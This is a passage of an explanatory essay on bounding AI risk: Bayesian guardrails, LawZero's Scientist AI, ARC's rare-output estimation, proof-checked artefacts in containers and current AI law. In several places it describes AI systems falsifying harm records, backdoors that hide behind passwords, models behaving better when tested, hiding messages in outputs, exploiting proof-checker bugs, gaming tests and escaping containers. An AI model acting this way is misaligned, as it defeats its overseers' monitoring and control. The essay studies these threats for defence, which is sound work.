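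The proof resembles an argument about share prices. If the price of a share doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches twenty times its starting price is at most one in twenty, since otherwise buyers could expect a profit. One divided by the probability of the true theory behaves like such a price. There is therefore at most a 5% chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to 1.67%, a twentieth of its prior value here. The cutoff is just below that, so the true theory stays on the list with at least 95% probability, however long the agent runs.

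The theorem doesn't require independent data, so it still holds when conditions change in ways that would invalidate a count of clean tests. But one of the theories considered has to be true. Suppose the payroll program reads the folder only on the last day of each month. None of the three theories describes this, so after 20 quiet days the guardrail approves the deletion, and nobody gets paid at the end of the month.

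Adding more theories makes such an omission less likely, but it also makes the guardrail block more actions. With a million equally likely theories, the cutoff for 95% confidence would have to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail would then keep many far-fetched theories, some of which would predict harm from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and the game exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. Up to 1,024 theories described how the options might produce rewards. With a very low cutoff, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. With a cutoff close to 1, explosions were common. Intermediate cutoffs did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

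For comparison, another guardrail used the true theory. It still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance per action, because 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit on each action therefore doesn't limit the risk of a whole run unless the number of actions is also limited.

A further difficulty is that the data contain only records of harm, not the harm itself. As long as the records are accurate, "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" predict the same data, so the guardrail can't use the data to determine which theory is right. If an AI falsified the records, the second theory would fit the data better. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as a harm in itself. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail will probably still include both theories before the first attempt at tampering, and can block it.

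Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for all plausible theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them, but say that how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in those estimates is an open problem. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, so a guardrail that relied on such a network would not yet provide the sound bound required at level 9 of the verifier scale.

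### The Scientist AI

LawZero wants to build a network that people could trust to estimate the probability of harm. It calls the design the Scientist AI because the network is meant to predict events without trying to influence them. Language models are trained to imitate people and then to produce responses that people approve of, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this training also gives the models goals of their own.

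The proposed training data would present most texts as claims that somebody made. The network would learn that a blogger called a drug safe, and would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Developers would also never reward the network for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, they might create a network that causes bank runs. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of past data, and a separate program, which people can audit, would decide whether to release each answer.

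The safety case that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training, a network's parameters are random, and some networks happen to be closer to the ideal predictor than others. At each level of closeness, a certain fraction of these networks is dangerous, and *R* is the largest of these fractions. Training can multiply the fraction at any level by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

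The proof takes only a few lines, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either of its two factors in practice. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, for a mental-health chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments per user, the guardrail might have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

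The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because the calculation treats the mistakes as independent. A network that wrongly treats one manipulative style of conversation as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that same reason. If 1% of the networks at some level had this flaw, *R* would be at least 1%.

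The argument that *C* is small relies on there being no reward for causing harm. Without such a reward, training is less likely to favour deliberate deception, but dangerous networks might still become more common by accident. Researchers could refute a small value of *R* by finding many dangerous networks at one level, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The theorem also leaves out deliberate misuse, mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, and agents that developers build around the predictor. It measures harm by the ideal predictor's probabilities, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for turning texts into labelled claims but give no finished method, and they leave the main experiments to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the result as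 a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The theorem's practical value depends on whether someone can bound *C* and *R* for a real network.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A tester who runs a model a million times can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because she will almost certainly see no failures in either case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate such probabilities by other means. Its paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating how often a model's output has a property that a program can check, given a specified distribution of inputs. The paper studies the simple case of estimating how often a model that always picks its most probable next token will pick one particular token.

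Importance sampling is a standard technique for estimating the probability of a rare output. Researchers search for inputs that produce the output, then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. But if the search misses another kind of input that causes failures, the estimate will be too low, and researchers will not be able to tell this from the result.

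*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting the path to the rare output into stages. A language model scores every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the most probable. Suppose one input in ten brings the forbidden token's score past a first level, one in ten of those brings it past a second, and so on through nine levels. The probability of passing all nine is then 10⁻⁹, and researchers might estimate each stage's probability from a thousand inputs instead of running the model billions of times.

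This works well if the score rises gradually. But a model with a back door might give the forbidden token a low score on every input that lacks a secret password, so passing the early levels would bring the search no closer to the password.

ARC's larger aim is to estimate a network's behavior by following its internal calculations rather than extrapolating from sampled outputs. It uses heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are independent unless someone has found a connection between them. The earlier section on neural networks described 100 contributions of +0.1 or −0.1, for which a proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the signs are random and independent, the probability of a total of 5 or more is about one in 3.5 million. This estimate is far more informative than the worst case, but it is not a bound, because a hidden connection between the contributions could make the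 true probability much higher.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of ARC's researchers, illustrates how heuristic estimation differs from sampling. Its example is estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A heuristic estimator presumes that half of all the numbers do and corrects this only for the 1,000 checked, so its estimate hardly moves from 50%. The researcher concedes that such an estimator can be badly wrong if the presumption is false. Its attraction is that a model's good behavior on the inputs people happen to test can't by itself mislead the estimator.

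The method has succeeded mainly on networks with random weights. An ARC algorithm estimates the average output of a simple network on random inputs by carrying statistics, such as the mean and variance, from one layer to the next. On average over random choices of the weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

Trained networks are harder because training creates connections that the presumption of independence doesn't account for. ARC hopes to record these connections as they form and supply them to the estimator. Inspecting the finished network may not be enough, because someone could scramble it so thoroughly that its weights would reveal only its behaviour. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such connections to improve an estimate.

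Estimating risk in real use also requires a description of what people will ask. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because nobody has optimised the real world to fool the estimator, whereas training might optimise a model to do so. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn how often people want help with homework, but much less so for attackers, who deliberately choose unusual inputs.

In *Returning to ARC*, executive director Paul Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every pattern in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the behaviour through training.

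*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. People could once have objected that no training process could determine when to replace separate facts about falling apples and pears with a general theory, and a search for explanations faces similar objections. The analogy makes ARC's plan less far-fetched, but it doesn't show that the search would be computationally feasible for a model with trillions of parameters.

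### What people would have to believe

| Source of the number | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Clean tests | The tests resemble future use, including attacks, and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them. |
| Bayesian guardrail | The true theory is on the list with a known minimum prior probability, and the guardrail calculates the probabilities correctly. |
| Scientist AI theorem | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level before training, and training doesn't make them much more common. |
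| Heuristic estimate | Nobody has missed a connection inside the network that matters, and the assumed inputs resemble real ones. |

Developers can check some of these beliefs for common failures by comparing test results with what happens in use, or a heuristic estimate with a large sample. If an estimator is right about events that happen once in a thousand runs, that gives some reason to trust it about events that happen once in a billion, but only a weak one, because the rarest failures may come from a different mechanism, such as a back door.

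A doubtful assumption also limits how small a bound can usefully be. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one of its assumptions has a 1% chance of being false. If it is false, the argument doesn't limit the risk, so the overall bound is only about 1%. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to that bound.

This applies to proofs as well, as the example of the car on ice showed. Three million representative tests may therefore be better evidence about ordinary, frequent mistakes than a proof that relies on a doubtful world model. Tests are much weaker evidence about deliberate deception by a capable model, and the alternatives depend on facts about networks that nobody can yet establish. A numerical risk limit in law would mean little unless it also covered the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

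## Can an untrusted AI be made to deliver proven work?

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a large AI may still be able to prove things about what it produces. The AI writes a program or design together with a proof that the work meets a specification, and people release the work only if a small, trusted checker accepts the proof. Nobody has to know whether the AI is honest, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it.

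David Dalrymple, who led the work on "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", ran a British research programme on this idea until 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use by building a containment vessel around it.

### One cycle

Suppose a company needs a program that sorts lists of numbers.

1. People write the specification. The output must be in ascending order and must contain the same numbers as the input, each as often as before. They also state their assumptions, such as that the list fits into memory.
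2. The AI receives the specification inside an isolated container. It writes a program and a proof.
3. A checker outside the container confirms that the proof concerns this program and this specification, that every step is valid, and that the AI has added no assumptions of its own.
4. If a step fails, the checker returns an error message and the AI tries again until its time runs out.
5. If every step holds, the program and its certificate leave the container. The AI's comments and explanations stay inside.
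6. The customer can run the checker again on her own computer before she uses the program.

The AI might write a program that takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof shows that after *k* steps, the first *k* numbers are in order and are the same *k* numbers as at the start. This is true for *k* = 1, because a single number is always in order. If it is true after *k* steps, inserting the next number in its place keeps it true. After the last step, this is true of the whole list, so the program meets the specification.

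A dishonest AI can still refuse to work or waste computing time. It could also try to leave a gap in the proof, so the checker looks for added assumptions. Lean, the language most AI systems now use for mathematical proofs, has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing step, and a checker that missed it would accept a supposed proof of any statement.

Proofs also help during training. Developers often reward a model for programs that pass tests, and the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is much harder to cheat this way, since a proof has to cover every case. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the British government body that funds the Safeguarded AI programme.

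### What people proved by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may touch. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved that its C code meets its specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and programming the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. That is roughly half a working day of proof for each line of code.

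Testing had found 16 defects in the kernel, and the verification found another 144. The finished proof rules out some of the most common ways of breaking into a system, such as sending it more data than it has room for. But it assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly.

CompCert, by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, removes the need to trust a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Leroy proved that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. He reported in 2009 that this took 42,000 lines of program and proof and about three person-years. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and the only wrong code they found came from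 parts that Leroy hadn't verified.

Neither project had to face a determined attacker, but HACMS did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this programme from 2012 to 2017. At the start, a team of professional attackers took control of a small drone. Researchers then rebuilt its software with verified components, and the attackers couldn't get in even with six weeks and the source code. Later the researchers installed seL4 on a Boeing helicopter and gave the attackers full control of the part of its computer that handled the camera. The attackers could crash that part but couldn't reach the rest of the system. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, cites this result as proof that the approach is possible in principle.

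The engineers did not verify the camera software. They needed a proof only for the kernel that isolated it, so a few thousand verified lines protected the helicopter from a much larger body of code. The proofs would not have stopped anyone from jamming the helicopter's radio.

The main obstacle was the amount of work a proof required. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines. At half a day per line, a proof would take nearly 70,000 person-years. That estimate is probably too low because, as Ammann notes, the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

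### How much of this AI can now do

AI progressed fastest in mathematics, where the statement to prove is usually short and already written down. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, trained by trying to prove or refute about 80 million statements in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a second system for geometry it reached a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants get nine hours for all six. By May 2026, the best systems solved over 90% of miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad-style problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

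In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproven step. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI said the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

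On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, and this time many had no machine-checked proof. They form 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected the argument with the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the majority that nobody has checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI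 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. That figure leaves out the failures among the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. If each family of results came from one problem and every attempt used the same amount of computing, each success would take about 32 hours with failures included, or about 11 times as much. That computing would still cost far less than a mathematician's time. With a checker, failed attempts cost money but do no other harm, because the gatekeeper discards them.

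AI models have improved more slowly at writing verified programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in most proof steps automatically. The rate was 44% in Verus, a tool for the widely used language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Verus is harder partly because programs have to handle machine numbers, which can overflow, as in the absolute-value program. GPT-5, the best single model on Verus, succeeded on 31% of the tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

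An easier benchmark, DafnyBench, supplies both the program and its specification, so the model only has to add the hints that the verifier needs. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. The *AxDafny* system (2026) reached 92.7% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These benchmarks measure success on exercises, most of them short, so they don't show how much less work a second seL4 would take. The mathematical results suggest that AI can now do much of what took Klein and colleagues about 20 person-years, but a kernel also has to run fast on real hardware, and its developers keep changing it.

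### Verified, but not what anyone wanted

The specification for sorting can be too weak, like the first one for the absolute-value program. If it required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls turning what people want into a formal specification "intent formalization", and in a March 2026 paper he described it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents.

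Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how badly this can go wrong. They used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method, in which an AI writes a program in Dafny and another tool translates it into Python, and then examined what the verifier had proved. In Dafny, a postcondition states what must be true of a program's result.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
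|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of those with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of those with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

In about nine out of ten accepted programs, the verifier had established only basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops, so the first row overstates how close AI is to solving verified programming. The method's prompt contained examples of correct results but never asked for a postcondition, and the verifier assumed those examples were correct instead of proving them. The last row is too strict, because a programmer can also write a good requirement directly into the program.

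A postcondition may also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. Their own system requires a separate specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed tests that the AI had not seen. Some of these failures may have causes other than a bad specification. The system's overall success rate on the second benchmark was only 7.8%.

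Specifications often leave out speed, so a correct proof doesn't guarantee a fast program. *AxDafny* verified 52 of 100 programming-contest tasks of medium difficulty. When run, 44 of the 52 programs were too slow, two used too much memory and six passed. The sorting program above is also slow. It needs about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers in random order, while better methods need about 20 million.

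*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes a different complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, that OpenAI's Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments. At one point, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that relies on four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. In a simpler test, Bastounis and his colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, which wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

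This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but much less for a proven artefact, because the customer relies on the program and the theorem about it and never needs the AI's explanation in English. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The customer does need the theorem to match what she meant. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but like Rice's theorem, this doesn't stop people from getting a particular specification right.

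One remedy is to test the specification. A benchmark that Vempaty and colleagues cite turns each postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers known to be wrong. For example, a postcondition that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak. These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so people still have to read the specification. seL4's most abstract specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of its C code.

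### The toolkit that ARIA is building

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million to make this kind of work routine. ARIA moved £18 million into tools after general-purpose AI improved faster than expected.

The first tool is a database called Kolm, in which large numbers of AI agents can build proofs together. Agents can add a theorem only with a proof, so everything in the database is true if its axioms and its checker are sound. Adding an entry doesn't require rechecking the old ones. If two agents make conflicting changes, the database identifies the requirement the changes jointly violate, whereas ordinary programming tools only show which lines of text differ. Dalrymple expects progress to come from "a million geniuses in a data center", and wants them to be able to rely on each other's results.

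ARIA also funds research on learned certificates, which prove properties of systems that keep changing. Suppose a controller halves a robot arm's distance *x* from its target every second. Then *x*² falls to a quarter of its value every second, which proves that the arm approaches its target and never moves further away from it. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Nobody can write one down by hand for a power grid that a neural network controls, so researchers train a second network to supply it. A verifier must then confirm that the quantity falls from every permitted state. The AI may use any method to find the certificate, because only this check has to be sound. But the check requires verifying neural networks, so it works best when both networks are small. Dalrymple therefore wants the large AI to design small networks that each do one thing.

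Ammann expects that people will mainly need to examine specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is therefore developing tools that help people write them and identify edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the faulty sorting specification, such a tool might show the customer an empty list and let her accept or reject it. If the results of Vempaty and colleagues are typical, these tools are the most important part of the toolkit. They are probably also the hardest to evaluate, because no checker can confirm that a person has understood what she approved.

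The first applications are in cybersecurity. Teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks each component, much as in HACMS. Dalrymple suggested starting with a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. But ARIA had mostly funded theory by the time of his interview. He expects useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

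### Problems with only one right answer

A specification for a sorting program leaves the program's author many choices, such as the names of variables and the order of some instructions. A hundred such choices, each between two options, are enough to hide a message of about 20 letters, which another AI might read. A design for a physical object leaves even more room for hidden messages.

Dalrymple proposes asking the AI only for things that have a single correct solution. His example is a protective mask. People specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of perhaps 50 further criteria that they may not care about, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature. The AI has to prove that exactly one design is best by these criteria. It can then hand over only that design or nothing, so it can't hide anything in the design. Refusing to answer and the time the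 AI takes could still carry a little information. If the operator releases every answer at a fixed hour, only the choice between answering and refusing remains, which is one bit per problem.

An answer that a computer file can describe is easy to make unique, because the last criterion can be to choose the file that comes first in alphabetical order. Proving that nothing better exists is much harder. For example, if a van has to make 20 deliveries and return to the depot, anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, but to prove that it is the shortest, the AI has to rule out about 2.4 quintillion other orders. Good software can do this for 20 stops by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for larger problems of this type. A mask would require a proof about every possible shape. An ordinary proven artefact only has to be good enough,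 so proving it takes far less work.

A unique answer can still be bad. If the criteria for the mask don't mention skin irritation, the best design might irritate the skin. Searching for an optimum makes this more likely, for the same reason that a capable system can cause harm that a proxy doesn't measure. So the method prevents the AI from exploiting its freedom to choose, but makes mistakes in the specification more serious.

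Dalrymple would use proven artefacts mainly for defence. To protect people from an engineered virus, he would have an AI design a factory for protective equipment and prove that its robots can make nothing else. He wouldn't try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless, which was the most contested proposal in the dispute over DNA synthesis. The factory is a much better target for proof because engineers can describe what it produces.

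In the same interview, he estimated that tasks for which people could write specifications with unique answers generate roughly 5% to 12% of GDP. He gave no calculation for this guess. He called the method quite restrictive, and even if his estimate is right, most of what people want from AI would lie outside it.

### Whether the container and the hardware hold

All of this assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the checker. While looking for a proof, an AI in a badly built container could attack the computer it runs on. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that were supposed to confine them, so the assumption may not hold.

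Dalrymple nevertheless calls confinement "the easy part". He points to a scale of five security levels from the American research institute RAND, and expects AI companies to reach the highest within a few years because they need protection from spies anyway, though he says nobody can reach it with current technology. RAND also designed the scale for protecting a model's weights from theft, and security against theft may not stop a model from escaping. Proven artefacts might help, since a container needs a verified kernel and a verified firewall. Developers could have today's weaker models build these before they need to confine stronger ones.

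Dalrymple accepts that a hostile superintelligence may also escape by persuading someone who talks to it to let it out. This is why step 5 keeps the AI's explanations inside the container.

An untrusted AI could also exploit bugs in the proof checker. In 2020, developers of Coq, the proof assistant that Leroy used for CompCert, wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Human mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI whose reward depends on getting proofs accepted might search for them. A smaller checker gives the AI less code to search, and operators can require two independently written checkers to agree.

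Finally, a proof about software assumes a model of the hardware. The verified compiler CompCert produced invalid instructions because its model of one processor left out the maximum size of a number in a certain instruction. Another program happened to reject them. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, in which one program works out another's secrets from tiny timing differences caused by the processor's methods of speeding up its work. The proofs about seL4 didn't rule this out because their hardware model didn't include timing. An AI that understood processors better than the people who modelled them could write a program that meets its specification and still leaks secrets.

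### Tools and agents

Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software and wants people to use it wherever it performs best, but *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises two objections to relying on it instead of general AI. He thinks explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also argues that a trivial loop can turn a tool into an agent. A user can ask the tool for the best next action as a robot command, carry out the command, and ask again.

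The first objection is right about most of the economy. Nobody can specify what makes a conversation or a lawyer's letter good, so there is nothing to prove, and a company that limited itself to proven artefacts would leave that business to its competitors. Even Dalrymple's guess leaves out at least 88% of GDP. Where a specification does exist, a proven program competes with an unproven one, which today's AI will often have written too. The proof takes extra computing time and may result in a slower program, as *AxDafny* shows, but that may be worthwhile for a firewall or a flight computer.

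Whether running a tool in a loop can turn it into an agent depends on what the tool does. A sorting program in a loop only sorts more lists, and a verified firewall already runs in a loop. Neither becomes an agent when called more often, because its specification fixes everything it may output. A tool that plans actions for any goal could become one. Even if a gatekeeper checks each robot command separately, a long series of permitted commands may together cause harm unless the specification covers the whole series.

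The objection is strongest for the AI in the container. This AI can already plan and write programs for any purpose, and its operator could turn it into a general agent just by switching off the checker. A proof can't prevent that, because the operator controls the machine that requires the proof. If the operator would earn more from the agent than from the 5% to 12% of tasks that suit the container, someone else would have to require the checker to stay on.

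## What do governments and developers require today?

As of December 2026, the main laws on highly capable AI mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk and to do what they published. They don't require developers to prove anything about a model, or to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a given figure. None of them would require an operator to keep a safety checker switched on.

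### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains what level of capability they consider potentially catastrophic and what they will do if a model reaches it. They must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

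*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares how the states define catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

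This definition quantifies the harm but sets no bound on its probability, so it is only part of a safety specification. A "material" risk could mean one in ten or one in a million per year, and the developer initially decides which.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An early State Senate version would have required developers to safeguard against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a duty about the model itself. The amended act uses the same basic template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

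Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's two chambers by 52 votes to 5 and 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July 2026. From 2028, it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, but the audit does not involve formal verification.

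Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 90% of a set of virology tasks, and a new model completes 85%. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests and applied its own rule correctly. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 90% was the right threshold, so a careless framework could pass the audit if the developer followed it.

The maximum penalty under the Illinois act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer the act covers. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so people injured by a model have to rely on ordinary liability law.

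What developers must do also depends on what counts as deployment. Under the bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for purposes other than research or evaluation. A company that uses a model only on its own computers doesn't have to publish a report on it, though it must send the state periodic summaries of the risks. This could be a serious gap. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the agent was using a model OpenAI had not released.

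### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The act doesn't specify what results the model must achieve in these tests.

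Developers can show that they comply by following a more demanding code of practice, published in 2025. The code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgment and describes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. In many cases, they must also use outside evaluators.

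Of the main rules, the code comes closest to requiring evidence that risk is below a stated level, but the developer sets that level. The code's examples of possible safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, and techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. These are formal guarantees or close to them, but no developer has to use the techniques.

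One document can satisfy several of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both California's law and the EU code, and OpenAI says it builds on the company's Preparedness Framework. A company's own risk categories can thus become commitments that a government may fine it for breaking. That is an improvement on a voluntary policy, although the company still writes the categories.

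China sets numerical pass marks. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to undergo a security assessment. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, at least 90% of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

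These numbers do not bound the risk of catastrophe. The standard mainly concerns content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. If a service gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, the method in the earlier section on bounds gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 12%. This holds only if the test questions resemble those real users ask, but the provider compiles the test questions. A rule that tolerates one bad answer in ten may make sense for offensive remarks, but it would be useless against instructions for making a pathogen.

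| Rules | Disclosure | Testing | Outside audit | Evidence that risk is below a stated level | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Yes | The developer describes its own | No | No | Test results, of the developer's choosing |
| Illinois | Yes | The developer describes its own | Yes, of compliance, from 2028 | No | Test results, of the developer's choosing |
| EU AI Act | Mostly to regulators | Yes | No | No | Test results |
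| EU code of practice | Mostly to regulators | Yes | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, but the developer sets the level | Close to a safety case |
| China | Mostly to regulators | Yes, with pass marks | No | Only for unacceptable content | Test results |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, since the test may be out of date within a year. It is a weaker reason to leave out a maximum probability of catastrophe, which wouldn't need updating with each new model. A better reason is that no developer could currently show that it had complied with such a limit.

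### How a safety case works

OpenAI's September 2026 statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, said that developers should need a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Other industries have long used safety cases, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

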